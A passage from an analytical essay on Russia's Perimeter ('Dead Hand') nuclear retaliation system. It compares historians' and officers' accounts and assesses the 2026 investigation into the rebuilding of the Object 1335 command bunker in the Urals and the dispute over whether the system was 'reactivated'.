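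Yarynich replied with an article called "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Hoffman says the two men were arguing about whether the system was automatic or semi-automatic, and that Yarynich defended the human firewall.

Ten years later Blair had moved towards Yarynich's position. In a 2003 article quoted by Slate, he wrote of "semi-automatic retaliation to a decapitating strike". In this version, if the system detected a nuclear explosion and received no communication from Moscow, it would give one person deep inside Mount Kosvinsky the authority and the means to launch. This person has a larger role than the team in Blair's 1993 account, because someone with the authority to launch can refuse to use it. But Blair still called the system a "doomsday apparatus", and Slate's writer, Ron Rosenbaum, understood him to doubt that this person would refuse.

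The 2003 article also helps locate the bunkers. Blair described Mount Yamantau, where Podvig's book had tentatively placed a guaranteed launch, as mainly a shelter for political leaders, with fragile communications because its quartz interferes with radio. Kosvinsky, by contrast, could send very-low-frequency signals through its granite. Blair got this information from American targeting officers rather than from Yarynich, the usual source. Kosvinsky had only recently come into use in 2003, and Blair thought it made up for the growing vulnerability of the radio posts near Moscow. This would explain why Hoffman puts the officers outside Moscow in the 1980s while General Khalin now speaks of the Urals.

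### Did Perimeter make Soviet leaders more patient?

Nicholas Thompson, an editor at *Wired*, made the most favourable case for Perimeter in 2009. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) says he drew on interviews with former Soviet arms officials and on US Defense Department documents. His outline of the system resembles Hoffman's, including the junior official in a bunker. But he told an interviewer, in a broadcast carried by KPBS (2009), that it "was built to deter the Soviet Union" from acting on a false warning. He argued that a leader who thought he had ten minutes to retaliate before he died might mistake a flock of geese for an attack and fire. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait for confirmation. Thompson concluded that Perimeter had probably made the world safer.

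The abandoned stop-order scheme gives this some support, because its designers had clearly thought about false alarms. But the Soviet Union rejected that scheme as dangerous, which is awkward for Thompson's argument.

The reasoning behind Thompson's claim is sound but incomplete. A leader under attack may fear that nobody will survive to order retaliation, and also that too few missiles will survive to carry it out. Perimeter helps only with the first problem, because its command rockets can transmit launch orders but can't replace missiles destroyed in their silos. The leader's willingness to wait therefore depends just as much on hardened silos, mobile missiles and submarines.

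Soviet planners did not clearly draw Thompson's conclusion either. Danilevich told BDM that better early warning and faster missiles had made an automatic trigger unnecessary. In other words, he saw a quick launch as a substitute for guaranteed retaliation, while Thompson expects the reverse. Twelve years after Perimeter went on duty, Blair (1997) was still warning about arsenals on "hair-trigger alert" and mistakes in the rush to answer a false alarm. The ability to launch quickly does not prove that leaders intend to do so, but nobody seems to have treated Perimeter as a reason to relax. Thompson did not name an alarm in which a Soviet leader waited because the system existed.

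Perimeter may also have shifted some of the danger of a mistaken launch from the leader to the crew in the bunker. Jeffrey Lewis, who interviewed Hoffman for Arms Control Wonk, worried about a crisis in which the system was already on, communications failed and a sensor gave a false reading. He recalled a similar danger at an American base in Greenland. The United States wanted to know at once if an attack destroyed the base, but bad weather often cut communications, so the Air Force kept a bomber in the air as another check, and there were radiation sensors on the ground. The bomber crashed and scattered plutonium over the sensors. Communications happened to be working that day, but if they had been down, every check would have pointed to a Soviet attack.

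### The cost of secrecy

Thompson's interviewer, Guy Raz, thought it odd that a country would build such a system and hide it. If the purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, secrecy didn't matter, because only they had to know. But the system could deter an American strike on the leadership only if the Americans knew about it, and Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping it secret was utter stupidity. George Shultz, the US secretary of state when Perimeter went on duty, had never heard of it.

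Secrecy probably weakened the calming effect too. American planners who believed they could prevent retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership had no reason to change their minds. Perimeter could reassure a Soviet leader about what would happen after his death, but while it stayed secret it did not make an attack on him less likely. He would also still have had only a few minutes to decide whether to turn it on.

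Hoffman says he has no proof of why the Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter, but he suspects that officials feared the Americans would target it. Thompson gives a similar reason. The fear was reasonable, since Blair later reported that American planners ranked Kosvinsky among their top targets in Russia. But Moscow could have announced the system without revealing where it was.

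## Is the system still in service? The evidence from 2011 to 2026

In December 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, reportedly told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, the Russian term for standing ready to carry out a wartime task. Karakaev was responsible for the missiles, so his statement is strong evidence that Perimeter was in service at the time. It does not show whether Perimeter is a set of command rockets waiting to relay an order or a machine able to give the order itself, since either would be on combat duty.

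In November 2018, Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel-general who led the rocket forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996, said that Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved". The blog post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* (2018) translates an Interfax report of his interview with the weekly *Zvezda*. When the interviewer asked whether Perimeter could guarantee retaliation, Yesin said that by the time it came into use, Russia would have few weapons left and could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. He thought Russia should switch to a doctrine of pre-emptive attack if the United States deployed missiles in Europe.

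Yesin's account fits Podvig's, because he describes a last resort for reaching the surviving missiles and does not mention sensors or an automatic response. But he had left his post 22 years earlier and did not explain what had improved. His remarks also raise doubts about Nicholas Thompson's argument that Perimeter allows leaders to wait, because Yesin believed the system worked and still wanted Russia to be ready to strike first.

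Another retired officer, Colonel Mikhail Timoshenko, contradicts the idea of unbroken service. He wrote in *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995, at the insistence of its American "friends", as part of the START I arms treaty. The same blog summarises his article and puts a question mark after the treaty's name. START I limited missiles and bombers, so it is hard to see why it would have required Russia to give up a communication system. The treaty might have hastened the retirement of the original command rockets, which were converted SS-17s, and Timoshenko may have mistaken this for the end of the whole system, but that is only a guess. Podvig's article of September 2026 does not address the claim.

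### New command rockets

Russia has replaced the command rockets as the missiles they were based on went out of service. Khodorkovsky lists two mobile types that followed the silo-based original: Gorn, based on the SS-20, and Sirena, based on the Topol intercontinental missile. Gorn cannot have lasted long, because the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20s.

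A newer version, Sirena-M, uses the Yars missile. Khodorkovsky gives 2025 as the planned delivery date, though the rockets may not have arrived on time. Podvig wrote on his website in 2022 about Sirena-M and its deployment at Yurya, a missile base in the Kirov region. Russia was clearly investing in this channel several years before anyone announced its revival.

### The mountain in the Urals

The September 2026 dispute was about Object 1335, the reserve command post inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen. Much of what is known about the post's early history comes from a poster about military unit 20003, which operates the site. The Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, found a photograph of the poster, and Podvig published a translation.

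According to the poster, the first proposals, made between 1975 and 1980, were for a command post with "absolute" protection, which Podvig explains as the ability to withstand a direct nuclear strike. It would communicate by reserve radio channels, and engineers showed for the first time that antennas could work deep underground. In February 1981 the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission ordered technical proposals for a site code-named Grot ("grotto"), which would be the backup central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Surveyors measured how well the rock conducted electricity and confirmed its "radio transparency". Construction began under a decision of 25 January 1982 and, according to the poster, "continues to the present day".

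The survey is consistent with what Bruce Blair heard about the mountain's granite. If he was also right that the site, as of 2003, had only recently come into use, then it took about twenty years to build and played no part in the Soviet system of the 1980s.

According to UNITED24 Media's *Putin’s Secret Mountain Bunker Is Key Node in Russia’s “Dead Hand” Nuclear System* (2026), which relays the Dossier Center's findings, President Vladimir Putin signed a secret decree in May 2005 for a new Perimeter control element. The information comes from General Khalin, who led the modernisation until 2010. By then, engineers had tested the new equipment and delivered it to Grot.

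In November 2020 Putin spoke publicly about a hardened command post for the nuclear forces. He may have meant Object 1335, since purchases for it were then close to their peak, but Russia has several command posts and the timing alone is not enough to tell which one he meant.

### Two and a half million documents

On 26 September 2026 the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation of the site. In *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), Danwatch says it collected more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military purchases, mostly during 2024. They included hundreds of original floor plans of missile bases. Danwatch used computer scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to get around the Russian authorities' repeated attempts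 to restrict access. The Insider puts the total at about 2.5 million documents and public records, with procurement files going back to 2011. The investigators also used satellite images and photographs that Russian soldiers had posted online.

They found that the Defence Ministry began placing thousands of orders for Object 1335 in 2018. Trucks carried steel, cement, transformers, rock-drilling machines and mine ventilation equipment along a new road to Kytlym, the village at the foot of the mountain. The orders also included earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

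Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. In 2020, contractors used 361.4 kilometres of cable, 5,429 light fittings, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units. Danwatch counts more than 600 kilometres of cable from 2018 to 2024. The Insider reports about 20,000 tons of steel, while UNITED24 Media reports 22,000. Danwatch compares the amount of steel to three Eiffel Towers, which fits the higher figure because the tower's iron frame weighs about 7,300 tonnes.

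UNITED24 Media also reports a figure of 56,000 tons of cement, enough for roughly 160,000 cubic metres of ordinary concrete. Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the concrete could have created at least 150,000 square metres of surface. Spread over that area, it would be about a metre thick. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line. Satellite images show large heaps of excavated rock, so the builders were enlarging the complex as well as repairing it.

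All this is excellent evidence of a major rebuilding project but weaker evidence of what the rooms are for, because a shelter for political leaders would need the same concrete, cables and filters. BFM.ru (2026), in *The Times: Россия вновь активировала ядерный объект «Мертвая рука»*, notes that The Times admitted it could not confirm the exact purpose of individual parts of the site. Arbatov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told BFM.ru that foreign press reports about the system were mostly conjecture.

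The link to Perimeter rests more on statements by Russian officers than on the purchases. In 2022 Khalin wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on "experimental combat duty", apparently a trial stage before full service. In 2025 a Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. Danwatch also interviewed former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general. These accounts and the unit's own chronology answer Arbatov's objection as far as the site's general purpose is concerned. The site is a command post for nuclear forces and houses at least part of Perimeter's control equipment.

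This is also a problem for Podvig's distinction between the command system and Perimeter. The officers who worked on the project use "Perimeter" more broadly, for the control equipment in the bunker as well as the rockets. Podvig is right that a bunker and a set of rockets are different things, but Khalin draws the dividing line in a different place.

### From "upgraded" to "reactivated"

Danwatch's headline claim that Russia had reactivated the system assumes that it had been dormant, which the purchases cannot show. According to Danwatch, military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. But Blair had described it in 2003 as newly in use and a top American target. Danwatch also mentions that Western intelligence services had watched the mountain since the Cold War.

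The procurement records also begin only in 2011, so they cannot show whether the site was idle in the 1990s or 2000s. Even low purchases before 2018 would prove little, because a finished bunker can operate for years without much new steel or cement.

Not all the experts went as far as the headline. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation at Stanford University, said that the mountain contained a command post of the rocket forces and Perimeter's control system. He added that the Dead Hand, by which he meant Perimeter, appeared to be undergoing a large-scale modernisation. His remarks appear in Russian in Esina (2026), *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*, an article in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Podvig does not dispute Lewis's account, except perhaps the name "Dead Hand". *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead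 Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet NV, also describes an upgrade.

Podvig disputed the claim of reactivation, telling The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated," although he agreed that Russia had built the facility. In his own article two days later, he accepted that Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade but said there was no sign that it had changed the command system's basic principles. He considered the Dossier Center's version the most interesting of the three stories, partly because it did not use the word "reactivation", and disclosed that the Dossier Center had quoted him.

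Russian commentators said much the same with less evidence. Belkin (2026) reports in *Эксперт Казаков* that the political philosopher Alexander Kazakov insisted that Perimeter had always worked around the clock and that its modernisation was "different news". Kazakov cited no documents, and anyone defending the reputation of Russia's nuclear deterrent would want to say this even if it were false.

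*Rossiyskaya Gazeta* likewise reported that Perimeter had been on duty since 1985, but it also repeated the most alarming version of the legend. It described a control system based on artificial intelligence that could determine on its own that a nuclear attack had occurred and launch the command rockets without an order from the Defence Ministry. It also described a timer that leaders could start after a warning, much like the abandoned stop-order scheme. The newspaper gave no source for either claim, and its official status does not necessarily make it a better source on Perimeter than a foreign newspaper. It also quoted a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", probably a garbling of Valery Yarynich's name.

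### One command post among several

Podvig also objected that Object 1335 is only one of many reserve command posts, some of them airborne. The Interfax report of Yesin's interview supports him, describing Perimeter as part of a larger Soviet system called "Link" that included command posts on Il-86 aircraft. In a crisis, three of these aircraft would have carried the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each could trail an eight-kilometre antenna and transmit launch orders even if every underground command post had been destroyed. Il-76 aircraft would have relayed the orders to distant regions and to submarines in the Northern and Pacific fleets.

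This description applies to the Soviet design and does not show how many of the aircraft Russia can still use. But the design did not depend on a single mountain, so an attacker who destroyed Object 1335 could not be sure of preventing retaliation, and a fault there would not necessarily disable the rest of the system.

But the site is more important than "one of many" suggests, and Podvig himself calls it an important element of the system. The Soviet Union planned it as the backup central command post for the whole missile force, with better protection than an aircraft on the ground can have. Russia then spent years enlarging it and installed new control equipment for Perimeter there.

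### Was the rebuilding a sign of paranoia?

Some coverage treated the project as evidence of Putin's state of mind. The Danish tabloid *B.T.* put "Putin is paranoid" in the headline of Christensen (2026), *Afsløring af dommedagsplan*. Podvig had rejected this interpretation two days earlier, arguing that a country with nuclear weapons needs a command system that can survive an attack and that building one is normal.

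He is right about paranoia. A Russian government that ignored the short flight time of American submarine missiles would be negligent.

Podvig also rejects the idea that the project shows renewed concern about American decapitation strikes, but the evidence on this point is less clear. Lewis thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities, and the use of 56,000 tons of cement in the mountain implies some worry of this kind. The worry may not be new, however. The first proposals for the site date from the 1970s and the decree for the new control element from 2005, so fear of losing the leadership seems to have been fairly constant. Something may have made it more urgent in 2018, when the large orders began, but it is unclear from the purchases what that was.

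The American bunker-busting bombs dropped on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 cannot have caused the purchases that Danwatch studied, which ran from 2018 to 2024. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at Norway's military academy, mentioned the use of these bombs in Iran when he told the investigators that Russia was protecting the site against all kinds of attack. The bombing may have made the Russian military more satisfied with the investment.

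### What began in 2023?

Andreyev's statement that Object 1335 went on combat duty in 2023 is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Podvig's account. Podvig says the unit's chronology "leaves no doubt" that the site had been operating for some time and was never deactivated. But continuous construction does not prove continuous service, because builders can work on a bunker for forty years before anyone relies on it to command missiles.

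The most likely explanation is that a new control system took over in 2023. Khalin's 2022 article was about putting Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty, and he did not describe the whole site as new. The dates also form a plausible sequence. Putin ordered the equipment in 2005, engineers delivered it by 2010, builders enlarged the complex from 2018, and the military tested the equipment before accepting it for service. Armed forces give new equipment a formal starting date even when it replaces something that already works. If this explanation is right, older equipment at Kosvinsky or elsewhere would have stayed in operation until the changeover, and Podvig's account would hold.

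However, according to The Insider, Andreyev wrote about the facility, not just its equipment. Object 1335 may therefore have spent the years since Blair's report in some form of trial or limited operation, without ever having full combat duty status. In that case, "reactivated" would be the wrong word, but Podvig would also be wrong to describe the reserve command post as long in service. The military may instead have taken a working command post off duty during the rebuilding and restored it in 2023. The bunker would then have been reactivated, but after a closure of a few years, not decades of neglect.

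None of these possibilities means that Russia revived Perimeter itself in 2023. Karakaev had said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and Yesin had said in 2018 that it was working. Podvig's case for continuity is therefore good for the system as a whole from at least 2011, but weaker for Object 1335, whose status before 2023 is uncertain. He has not yet answered Timoshenko's claim that Russia took Perimeter off duty in the 1990s.
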